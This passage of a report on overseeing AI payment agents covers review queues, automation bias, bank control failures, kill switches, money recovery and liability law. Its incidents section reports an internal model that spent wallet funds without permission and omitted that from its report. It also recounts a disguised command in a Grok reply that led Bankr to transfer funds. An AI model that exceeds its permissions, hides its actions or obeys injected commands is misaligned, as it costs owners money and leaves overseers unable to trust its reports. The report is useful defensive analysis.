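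One of the warnings concerned the order's total value, but a data feed was down, so the trader saw only a message that the software couldn't find the value. The same fault made another field show −58,000,000, which was close to the number the trader expected. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that showed the correct total for what remained of the order after automatic blocks, about $196 billion.

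Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later, and it lost $48 million. A monitoring team covering for colleagues on leave didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders, and a second monitoring team didn't send its email until 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader noticed the mistake from a separate system that measured the trading desk's risk. In the UK, the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

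For a payment queue, the case suggests that a reviewer who can dismiss 711 warnings with one button is making only one decision, and that reviewers need a figure from a source other than the form they are checking. It also supports fixed limits. Citigroup's New York desk had automatically blocked such orders above a set total value since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident. But the trader was checking their own order, so the case provides little evidence of how often an independent reviewer would miss such an error.

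Citibank had independent reviewers when it sent out far too much money in August 2020. It meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, as Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) recounts. To do this, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account. The diversion required entries in three fields, but staff filled in only one. One person entered the payment, a second checked it and a third approved it, all believing that one field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but did not show the amount.

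Citibank sent out almost $900 million. Some lenders, who were owed about $559 million, refused to return their share, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). The court vacated a 2021 ruling that had let them keep the money.

If three reviewers each caught 70% of errors independently, only 2.7% would get past all of them. But reviewers who have learned the same wrong procedure will miss the same error, however many there are. The marketplace should therefore have its second reviewer work out from the supplier's invoice how much money should leave the account, without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. The Revlon case isn't evidence of how often a second approval fails, because payments that reviewers correct don't end up in court.

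### Alerts cut to fit the staff

Banks must monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious ones to the authorities. To reduce the number of alerts it had to review, U.S. Bank set its monitoring software to produce only a fixed number each month from at least 2009 until 2014, according to *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for most of that period. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts reviewed depended increasingly on "staffing levels" and that this was a risk.

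The bank had good evidence that the caps were causing it to miss real problems. Its staff regularly investigated a sample of the alerts just below the cut-off. In November 2011 they concluded that, on average, half of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the sampling instead.

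Another rule blocked new alerts from certain searches on any account that had already produced one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A limited review of three searches found that this had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth investigating. When the bank later reviewed part of the period, it filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of activity that alert suppression had hidden. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty for the bank's violations as a whole and later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000.

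The marketplace could easily make the same mistake. If its managers raise the hold threshold whenever the queue gets long, the number of holds will always match the number of reviewers and the reports will look healthy. The comparison is limited, though, because U.S. Bank's alerts led to reports about activity that had already happened, whereas the marketplace holds a payment before it leaves. The 50% figure also can't be applied to invoices, because a suspicious transaction isn't necessarily a wrong payment.

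Shinhan Bank America, a New York bank, let a backlog of alerts grow. In *Fintech Focus*, the law firm Jenner & Block describes the regulators' actions and reports that the bank's anti-money-laundering department was "chronically" short of staff and had a sizable backlog of alerts, so the bank filed reports late. Such a backlog can stay out of sight until a regulator asks about it. Unpaid suppliers would complain to the marketplace within days, which is healthier, but a manager under pressure may then tell reviewers to clear everything by Friday.

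### How people do at catching rare errors

Reviewers may catch fewer than the assumed 70% of errors, since evidence suggests that people do worse when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Errors in the marketplace's queue are even rarer, at 0.4%.

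Part of this effect may come from answering too fast. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. The marketplace could easily offer a similar chance by waiting a minute after each approval before it sends the money. The delay would help only if the reviewer noticed the mistake. Reading an invoice is a different task from searching a picture, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

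Reviewers of agent payments also risk automation bias because the agent has already proposed an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events.

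Experience only partly protects reviewers from following a wrong recommendation. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and made some of the ratings wrong on purpose. The least experienced group rated about 80% of the images correctly when the AI was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These specialists could see the original image and judge it for themselves. A payment reviewer who sees only the agent's summary has less information to work with.

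The number of requests matters too. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (2017), Ancker and colleagues studied records of reminders shown to 112 clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in a patient's visit, and repeated reminders lowered it further. The study was observational, so visits with more reminders may also have differed in other ways. The clinicians responded to overload by ignoring reminders, but an overloaded payment reviewer is more likely to click "approve", since that empties the queue without complaints from suppliers.

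Data on AI agents come mostly from programming. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, covers late 2025 and early 2026. It found that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for problems, which is reasonable for code they can undo.

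The 93% figure doesn't by itself prove that people click without thinking, though it is often taken that way. Most of the requests were probably fine. In the marketplace's queue, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.6% of calls, and a reviewer who approved everything without looking would be right 99.6% of the time.

### What the reviewer should see

The review screen should make likely errors visible in the four minutes available. Most importantly, the facts on it should come from a source other than the agent.

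| On the screen | Where it comes from | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence stating what approval will do, with amount, payee and destination account | The payment instruction itself | A wrong amount or recipient |
| The invoice as the supplier sent it | The company's mail or document system | A misread figure, or a document that isn't an invoice |
| Past payments to this payee, including any for the same order | The accounting system | Duplicates and split invoices |
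| Fields that have changed, with old and new values side by side | The supplier register | A thief's bank account |
| The mandate's terms and the amount left under its caps | The gateway | A purchase outside the agent's authority |
| The reason for the hold | The gateway | Whatever the rule was written to find |
| The agent's explanation, labelled as such | The agent | A misunderstanding of the task |

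For the packaging supplier's invoice, the top line might read "Sends $84,000 to an account added yesterday; this supplier's usual invoice is $8,000 to $9,000." Citibank's approvers might have stopped the payment if the top line had shown the full amount about to leave the bank.

Reviewers should see the agent's explanation only after they have looked at the invoice and recorded an initial judgment. The Dratsch study suggests that people who see the machine's answer first find it hard to disagree with it. The explanation is worth showing afterwards, because one that doesn't match the invoice is a warning sign. The invoice may also contain text meant to influence the reviewer, such as "pre-approved by your finance director", so anything from outside the company needs a clear border around it.

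If the review software can't retrieve a fact, the reviewer shouldn't be able to release the payment until someone has found it. Citigroup's software let users dismiss a missing value like any other warning. The reviewer also needs a way to ask a question or pass the case on. Rejecting a payment should take no more clicks than approving it, and tired reviewers will approve payments if only rejections require a written reason.

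Each hold should show the reviewer a short, ranked list of reasons. If a payment breaks six rules because the supplier has changed banks, the reviewer should see one line about the bank account, with the other reasons collapsed beneath it.

### Who goes first, and when time runs out

Reviewing the calls with the largest expected saving per minute first is better than reviewing them in order of arrival, which would leave a suspicious invoice behind hundreds of small refunds. Reviewing an $8,400 invoice from a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday saves an average of $294, as the holding formula showed, or about $37 a minute if the review takes eight minutes. Reviewing a $40 refund with a 1% chance of being wrong saves an average of 28 cents, or 14 cents a minute if it takes two minutes. The refund might never reach the front under this rule alone, so its priority should rise as its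 deadline approaches.

The marketplace's deadlines might look like this:

| Held call | A reviewer opens it within | It goes to a supervisor after | The gateway denies it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud purchase during a sale | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Seller payout | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Buyer refund | 4 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Supplier invoice | 4 hours | 1 working day | 2 working days |
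| Change of a payee's bank details | 4 hours | 1 working day | 3 working days |

These limits affect when reviewers need to work. If holds arrive evenly around the clock and all reviewers work the same eight-hour shift, about 2,700 calls are waiting each morning, and some seller payouts have already expired. The company has to staff a night shift or schedule its payouts for reviewers' working hours.

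The gateway should never release a payment because nobody reviewed it in time. Otherwise, an attacker could flood the queue with a few thousand odd-looking refund requests and wait for a fraudulent invoice to be approved automatically when its review period ends. Expired payments should be denied, but a buyer who is owed $40 shouldn't lose it because the reviewers were busy, so an expired refund or payout has to open a customer support case with a named person responsible. A payment that is resubmitted after expiring should keep its original place in the queue.

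Escalation works only if the supervisor has time and knows more than the reviewer. The Citigroup desk covering on the bank holiday normally watched orders from outside clients and had little practice with internal ones. A supervisor who receives 200 escalations in an hour can't examine each one any more closely than a reviewer would, so when escalations rise, the company should pause whatever is causing them.

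### Making the queue smaller without hiding errors

Grouping duplicates is usually the easiest improvement. If 400 held invoices come from one misread template, a reviewer can check a handful, find the common fault and reject the whole group. Approving a group is riskier, because a thief may have slipped a fake invoice in among the real ones. Every invoice in the group should have the same payee, bank account and reason for the hold, and a reviewer should check any that differ individually. Under its 90-day rule, U.S. Bank's software made the mistake of discarding later alerts on an account, when it could have attached them to the open case and moved that case up the queue.

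Fraud and anti-money-laundering teams also use automated triage. Software scores each alert, closes those that match a harmless pattern and sends the rest to analysts, who pass hard cases to specialists. This can greatly shorten the queue, but nobody reviews the alerts that the software closes.

In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, issued an order against Community Federal Savings Bank, partly over its alert triage system. The system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that needed further review, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Financial Services Perspectives (2026) adds that the bank had not tuned its alert thresholds to its payment-processing business. American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program* reports that this business had grown quickly relative to the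 bank's size since 2020. The bank told American Banker that it had been improving its systems since mid-2024 and that the rest of the work was well underway.

Suppose the marketplace's triage closes half of the 4,000 held calls and wrongly clears two of the 16 errors. The remaining 14 errors are easier to find because they now make up one in 143 calls. But if reviewers still catch 70%, they stop fewer than ten errors, compared with 11 before. Triage stops more errors only if the extra time per call raises the catch rate above 80%. If the company uses the time saved to cut staff, it spends less on review but lets more wrong payments through. That may be a fair trade, but someone should make it knowingly. Staff also need to check a random sample of closed calls every day, even when the results are unwelcome.

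Planted test cases help to measure and improve reviewers' attention. Airport security systems similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of bags. If one call in 50 is a planted error, the marketplace runs about 80 tests a day, which take just over five hours to review. With the tests included, reviewers see an error roughly once in 42 calls, and they learn promptly what they missed. In a follow-up to their luggage study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses in the periods that followed. The gateway has to stop an approved test from moving real money. Staff should base new tests on recent frauds, or reviewers will learn to recognise the fakes.

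Moving reviewers to another task every 30 to 60 minutes is a sensible way to address tiredness. In Mackworth's 1948 experiments, people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed about 15% in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Payment review is more varied than watching a clock, so the decline may be slower. Rotating people between refunds and supplier fraud also spreads knowledge, but only after they have trained on both.

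None of these measures can handle a large burst, so the gateway also needs a way to slow the agents. With 53 reviewers clearing 795 calls an hour, a queue of 400 means a wait of about half an hour. The marketplace could slow the agents' non-urgent payments when the queue reaches 200 and stop accepting them at 400. Each agent and each supplier should also have a smaller limit, so that one faulty template doesn't stop every refund. These limits cap the payments awaiting review, whereas U.S. Bank capped the alerts and let the transactions continue unexamined. Some people would wait longer for their money, and an attacker who can trigger enough holds could delay genuine payments.

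If only one of these remedies were available, slowing the agents would probably be the best choice, because it still works when the volume is more than the rules, triage and reviewers can handle. For everyday load, grouping reduces reviewers' work the most and adds the least risk.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

Since careful and careless reviewers approve almost the same share of calls, the marketplace needs other measures.

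| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | The rate falls, or differs between shifts | The new tests are harder |
| Time per decision | Many approvals within seconds, even for long invoices | Repeated payments that the reviewer knows well |
| Source document opened | Approvals without opening it | The screen already shows the key part |
| Approvals by queue length | Fewer rejections when the queue is long | The extra calls come from a harmless glitch |
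| Blind second review of a sample | The second reviewer often disagrees | The policy is unclear |
| Errors found after approval | Complaints about payments that a person released | A fraud no reviewer could have seen |
| Calls closed without a conclusion | A large or growing share | Missing documents |

Planted errors are the best of these because the company knows the right answer. At 80 tests a day, a month of results gives a precise catch rate for the whole team, but each reviewer would see only about 30 tests, too few for a precise individual rate. A reviewer who caught 21 of 30 could have a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 83%, so a ranking of reviewers after one month would mostly reflect luck.

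Counting real rejections is even less reliable. A reviewer who handles 1,500 calls a month sees about six real errors and should stop about four. The chance of stopping none is around 1.5%, so in a team of 53 it will happen to someone in most months, even though it looks damning for that reviewer.

When reviewers close many cases without a conclusion, the problem may be training more than effort. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that reviewers at the UK bank Monzo had closed nearly half of alerts as "undecided", and that the FCA found the staff were poorly trained and under-resourced. The FCA notes that Monzo greatly increased its financial-crime staff between August 2020 and April 2021.

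The company should also count wrongly rejected payments. If reviewers reject just 1% of the correct payments in the queue, they stop about 40 of them a day along with the 11 bad ones. If a manager rewards rejections, reviewers will stop more of both kinds, and fraud reports won't include the buyers and sellers whose money is stuck.

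## Stopping agents and recovering money

Reviewers see only the payments that the gateway holds. The marketplace also has to watch the payments that the gateway releases, because a fault that no rule covers will appear among them first. As before, all of the marketplace's figures are invented.

### What to watch after release

The most useful check compares spending with a forecast. A cap has to leave room for the busiest legitimate day, so on a quiet day an agent can spend far more than it should without reaching it. Suppose 40 agents each have a cap of $5,000 a day and together normally spend $60,000. They could spend $200,000 with every payment still within its limits. A company-wide cap of $150,000, set for the December sale, would still allow $90,000 of excess spending. Comparing spending with an hourly forecast for each agent and for the whole company could reveal the problem by mid-morning.

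A sudden rise in payments to new payees can mean that a thief has found a way past the checks, even if each payment is small. Repeated failures of the same payment suggest an agent stuck in a loop or a bank API that has changed. A sudden run of denied calls is easy to overlook because no money moves. It may mean that the agent is following someone else's instructions, but often the cause is a new policy that is too strict, which the marketplace would also want to know about.

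Davidovic and Tourpe warn that agents built on similar models may react to the same signal by paying at the same time, which can drain the cash available during the day. If 30 agents each paid a $10,000 bill early because of the same discount notice, each payment would look sensible on its own, but together they would leave the company with $300,000 less by noon than it expected.

Alarm thresholds need to keep false alarms manageable. Checking 50 agents every hour means 1,200 checks a day, so if one check in 200 raises an alarm by chance, staff get six false alarms a day. The gateway could slow the agent for small deviations and call a person only for larger ones.

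### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A large share-trading firm missed warnings and lost more than $460 million in one morning, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the flag that had once switched the old code on. The old code also no longer stopped when a customer's order was complete, because Knight had moved the function that counted traded shares in 2005 without retesting the rest.

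On 1 August, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails about the error between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, which eventually cost it roughly $10 million a minute.

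Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when volume was high. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident, so technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there too. Knight would have done better to disconnect the system before looking for the cause.

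Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but didn't examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under the SEC's market access rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

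The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to a securities market. Under the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total set in advance;
- reject orders with an abnormal price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates;
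- limit access to people and accounts that the broker has approved;
- give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits. It must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that manual checks are enough only if no electronic system is involved before the trade. Brokers choose their own dollar thresholds but should be prepared to show why they chose each one and how it limits their losses. A broker with separate risk systems has to coordinate them.

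Most of these controls would suit payments. The marketplace also needs to compare what leaves a system with what entered it, a check that Knight lacked. If the warehouse received 100 returns in an hour, the refund agent shouldn't send 1,200 refunds.

Mistaken payments can be harder to recover from than mistaken trades. Knight got shares for its money and lost about 7% of the $6.65 billion in positions it accumulated. A company that pays the wrong account gets nothing in return and can lose the full amount. Stock markets also have trading halts and rules for clearly erroneous trades, whereas a company usually has to pursue mistaken bank transfers one by one.

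A broker can put its controls at the point where its orders reach the market, but an agent might pay through a bank, two card issuers and a crypto wallet, none of which records its total spending. Davidovic and Tourpe note that stop mechanisms in algorithmic trading typically rely on regulated intermediaries, central control and clear accountability, all of which may be weaker when agents work across several platforms.

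### A runaway refund agent

Suppose an update to the marketplace's returns system causes the refund agent to treat "return requested" as "return received". The agent starts sending 20 wrong refunds a minute, each for $40, so the company loses $800 a minute. The limits per payment and per payee don't stop them, because each refund is small and goes to a different buyer's original card.

| Time until someone stops it | Wrong refunds without a cap | Loss without a cap | Loss with a $5,000 cap |
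|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 40 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 45 minutes | 900 | $36,000 | $5,000 |
| 8 hours | 9,600 | $384,000 | $5,000 |

The agent reaches the cap after 125 refunds, which takes 6 minutes and 15 seconds. The gateway should then pause the agent, because otherwise it would send another 9,475 refunds to the review queue over the rest of the eight hours. The cap also keeps the refund call within tier 2, where the marketplace had put it, which covers harm of up to $10,000. Without a cap, the loss passes that amount in 12.5 minutes.

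The table assumes that the cap covers a rolling 24 hours and that the agent has spent nothing else in that time. With an hourly cap of $5,000, the loss over eight hours would be $40,000. If five copies of the agent had the same fault and each had its own daily cap, they could together lose $25,000.

This cap allows only 125 refunds a day, which is too few for a busy refund agent. If the agent normally sends 2,000 a day, the marketplace could instead tie its cap to the value of the returns the warehouse has confirmed. The agent's misreading would then not affect how much it could spend.

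### From slowing one agent to stopping everything

The marketplace needs several ways to intervene, so that staff don't have to choose between doing nothing and shutting everything down.

| Response | Who may order it | Takes effect within | Harm from the stop itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow one agent | The gateway automatically, or any reviewer | Seconds | Correct payments arrive late |
| Revoke its mandate | The agent's owner, or the treasury manager on duty | 2 minutes | Correct payments stop too, and staff have to take over |
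| Close one payment rail | The treasury manager on duty | 5 minutes | Every agent on that rail stops, and some payees can't receive money another way |
| Stop all outgoing payments | The treasury manager or the head of security on duty | 10 minutes | Buyers, sellers and suppliers go unpaid, and the company may owe penalties |

Slowing an agent reduces losses but doesn't stop them. At ten refunds a minute instead of 20, the faulty agent would still lose $192,000 in eight hours without a cap. One authorised person should be able to order any of these stops, because at 20 refunds a minute, each minute spent finding a second person costs another $800. Restarting the agent should require two people, after someone has found the cause.

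Davidovic and Tourpe recommend graduated responses, with control spread across the payment chain, because a kill switch creates its own risks. A single central switch may fail when the company needs it, for example if it runs on the gateway and the gateway has broken. The marketplace should also be able to freeze its cards and have the bank suspend its API key, using logins that don't depend on the gateway. Staff should practise both.

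A kill switch also gives attackers another target. Someone who can't steal the money might threaten to block every seller's payout instead. The switch needs strong authentication and a log of who used it. If alarms can stop payments automatically, an attacker may not need access to the switch, because a batch of strange invoices sent to one agent could set off an alarm. Automatic stops should therefore affect only the agent or rail concerned, and a person should decide whether to stop everything. The company-wide cap is an exception, because it has to block further payments whatever the cause.

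One stop can also trigger another. If the gateway pauses a refund agent and gives its work to a second one, the second agent's volume doubles, which sets off the same alarm. It would be safer to leave the paused agent's work waiting until someone has examined the fault.

Bankr, a crypto service that trades on plain-language instructions, halted all swaps, transfers and token launches on 19 May 2026 after finding that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026). The halt also interrupted service for unaffected users. A platform's halt can't protect a wallet if the thief has its private key, and Bankr told victims to move their remaining assets to new wallets immediately.

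### Recovering the money

Once the agent has stopped, staff should try to cancel any pending payments, since that is much easier than getting the money back later.

| Rail | If the payment is pending | If the money has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | Freeze the card and ask the merchant to cancel | Ask for a refund, then dispute the charge if the card scheme's rules allow it |
| Card refund | Ask the processor to cancel | Ask the buyer to repay or agree to a new charge |
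| ACH or direct debit | Ask the bank to remove it from the unsent batch | Request a reversal promptly, if the error qualifies |
| Wire | Ask the bank to cancel before release | Send a recall request, and report suspected fraud to both banks |
| Instant transfer | Cancel any payments scheduled for later | Request a return of funds immediately |
| Stablecoin | Stop the wallet from signing more transactions | Ask the recipient to return it, and ask the issuer about a freeze |

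Mistaken card refunds are hard to recover because chargebacks protect cardholders, not merchants. After eight hours without a cap, the marketplace would have 9,600 buyers to contact, which would take 800 hours at five minutes each. Emailing them all would be faster, but thieves can copy such an email, so the marketplace should ask buyers to log in as usual and not include a payment link.

Staff also have to preserve the evidence before anyone restarts or updates the agent. They should copy the gateway's log, the agent's prompt and model version, the documents it read, its mandate, any AP2 receipts and the bank's replies.

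Next, staff reconcile the bank's records with the gateway's and with what the company owed, since some of the refunds may have been correct. Payments with an unknown outcome should stay reserved. Staff also have to check for double recovery, which can happen if a buyer repays $40 and the processor then cancels the same refund.

The marketplace needs to tell the bank or processor about the problem first, because it may still be able to stop some of the payments. The marketplace then has to tell the people affected, its insurer, and any regulator or business partner entitled to notice. It should also record how much it recovers on each payment rail, and use those figures to replace the 80% recovery rate it assumed when deciding which payments to hold.

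### Documented incidents

Few public reports describe agents sending money wrongly, and most involve crypto. Anyone can see a transfer on a public blockchain, whereas a company can keep a mistaken bank payment private.

In *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, Grigera Naón (2026) summarises OpenAI's report of the best-documented case, which occurred on 26 June 2026 and involved almost no money. OpenAI had asked an internal model to update a crypto trading app and run it on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, but hadn't given it permission to spend any tokens. After failing to get free tokens, the model found a funded wallet whose recovery phrase was public and used it to pay the fees. According to its logs, it considered whether it had permission, then decided the spending was acceptable, partly because the tokens had no cash value. The model left the spending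 out of its final report, so a company that reconciled payments only against its agents' reports would have missed it. OpenAI discovered it in an audit 91 days later.

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde reportedly gave away everything in its crypto wallet after a user jokingly asked for a small sum. Infobae's *Intentó hacer una broma a un agente IA* (2026) puts the value at about €200,000, but the recipient could cash out only tens of thousands of euros because the token had few buyers. The agent had no transfer limit. The explanation is less certain than the transfer itself, because part of the story comes from the agent's own humorous posts and the agent was promoting a memecoin (a joke cryptocurrency) that could benefit from publicity.

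In another 2026 incident, an attacker got Grok, xAI's AI assistant, to repeat a disguised command in a public reply, according to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*. Bankr's bot treated the reply as an instruction and transferred about $200,000 in tokens from a wallet linked to Grok's account. An earlier version of Bankr had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but its developers hadn't carried the block over to the latest version. The report is second-hand, and the claim that 80% of the money has been returned comes from Bankr's developer.

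The cause of the breach of 14 wallets at Bankr is disputed, so it is too early to count it as an agent's mistake. Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, blamed manipulation of the AI agent and identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000. But one victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his account, which suggests that the thief got his private keys another way.

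Arizona's criminal investigation of OpenAI has not yet added a confirmed payment to the list. Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) also describes a California lawsuit alleging that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests but publicly reported only 27 incidents. These incidents may not have involved payments, but if the allegation is true, published cases are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave.

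## Who bears the loss from a wrong payment

When nobody can recover a wrong payment, the law and the contracts determine who bears the loss. Suppose a customer tells an agent to book a hotel in Geneva next week for no more than $700. The agent might book a real hotel in Genoa for $640, or it might pay $640 to a fraudster's website for a Geneva hotel that doesn't exist.

The customer can complain to the bank about the money taken from the account, or to the agent's provider about the agent's bad choice. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, the US law firm Goodwin considers the dispute with the bank largely settled in US law. It sees the greater legal risk in the dispute with the provider, which no statute resolves.

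### Authorising a hotel nobody has chosen

When the customer gives the instruction, nobody knows which hotel the agent will pay or how much. Ruggle argues that Swiss contract law can still accept the instruction as authorisation, provided the mandate is definite enough to show later which payments it covers. Because the agent has no legal personality and can't hold authority as an employee would, a court would ask when to treat a software-generated instruction as the customer's own.

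Ruggle separates the authority to choose the hotel from the authority to pay for it. A payment can be authorised even if no careful agent would have chosen that hotel. In that case the bank may let the debit stand, and the customer's claim is against whoever promised to make the choice. Staying under $700 isn't enough to meet that party's duty to work diligently in the customer's recognisable interests.

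The Genoa booking is a harder case because the customer did specify Geneva. Under Swiss case law, a bank that pays without a valid instruction in principle bears the loss, though contract clauses and fault on either side can change this. But a limit agreed between the customer and the agent's provider doesn't necessarily bind the bank. If the bank knew only about the $700 cap, it has a good argument that the Genoa payment was authorised. If it had agreed to allow only Geneva hotels, the customer's position would be much stronger.

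### Three sets of US rules

In the US, the answer depends on how the agent pays.

If an AI agent pays from a consumer's bank account or with a debit card, Regulation E applies. This federal regulation implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers, usually to $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. However, the definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" the card or login, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, this exclusion applies even when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority given.

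Goodwin reads these rules as covering AI agents, so a customer who hands over a login bears the loss from the Genoa booking. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Arruda Rosenthal and colleagues, treats it as unresolved whether giving an agent access satisfies Regulation E's authorisation requirements, and notes that the regulation doesn't address what happens when an agent violates its instructions. The text leaves room for argument because a "person" under Regulation E is a human being or an organisation. The agent's provider could be the person who received the login, but that reading doesn't fit a customer who runs an agent on their own laptop. A court might then treat the payment as the customer's own, and the customer would still bear the loss.

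When a fraudster deceives the agent, who bears the loss depends on who starts the transfer. If the agent sends $640 to the fake hotel, the payment is probably authorised, just as it would be if the customer had believed the website. Instantnewsbellaire's *New Wells Fargo Transfer Policies* reports that Wells Fargo's terms have said since May 2025 that a transfer the customer authorises isn't "unauthorized" merely because of deception. If the website instead tricks the agent into revealing the customer's login and the fraudster uses it to take $2,000, the customer has a good claim to a refund. The customer never furnished the login to the fraudster, and the commentary treats transfers by someone who obtained access through fraud as unauthorised.

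Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct makes it reasonable to think that someone is allowed to act for them. Goodwin argues that apparent authority could cover an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions.

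Regulation Z also lets credit card customers dispute a charge for goods or services that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The customer must normally write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The claim over the fake hotel is strong even if the agent had authority to pay, because the hotel delivered nothing. The claim over the hotel in Genoa is much weaker, because that hotel is ready to provide the room the agent ordered.

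Business transfers and wires come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in much the same form. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a signed API request from an approved network address. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The customer can avoid being bound by proving that the order didn't come from anyone it had entrusted with payments, or from anyone who gained access through its systems or a source it controlled. The marketplace could hardly prove this about an order from its own agent.

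Article 4A gives the marketplace a reason to send the bank its limits in writing. To rely on the security procedure, the bank must also show that it complied with any written agreement or instruction restricting which orders it may accept. A $5,000 cap in the gateway can help a claim against the bank only if the bank has also received it. Even then, the cap won't help if a fake $900 invoice names the packaging supplier but gives a thief's account number. The receiving bank may generally rely on the number unless it knows that the name and number identify different people.

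### Consent and refunds in the EU and UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. UK regulations contain nearly the same rule. The agreement matters because a customer who has agreed that an agent may confirm payments has consented in a different form from one who must approve each payment on a phone.

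Strong customer authentication complicates this. For most online payments, the customer must see the amount and payee, and the authentication code must be tied to both. Someone who approves "a hotel in Geneva" has seen neither. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests several ways an agent might still comply. The agent could use a token created after the customer authenticated once, or the customer could authenticate and authorise the agent during set-up. The exemption for trusted payees might also work, but only if the agent pays a booking site the customer has already listed, since the hotel is new. The article cautions that such an arrangement must meet the requirements in substance as well as form.

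If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50, or £35 in the UK, when a thief uses a lost or stolen card or login. A customer who was grossly negligent with the login can lose the whole amount, and a bank might well argue that typing a password into an agent's chat window counts as gross negligence. But if the bank didn't require strong authentication, the customer generally bears nothing unless they acted fraudulently. The burden of proof is on the bank, and a record that someone used the correct login isn't necessarily enough to meet it.

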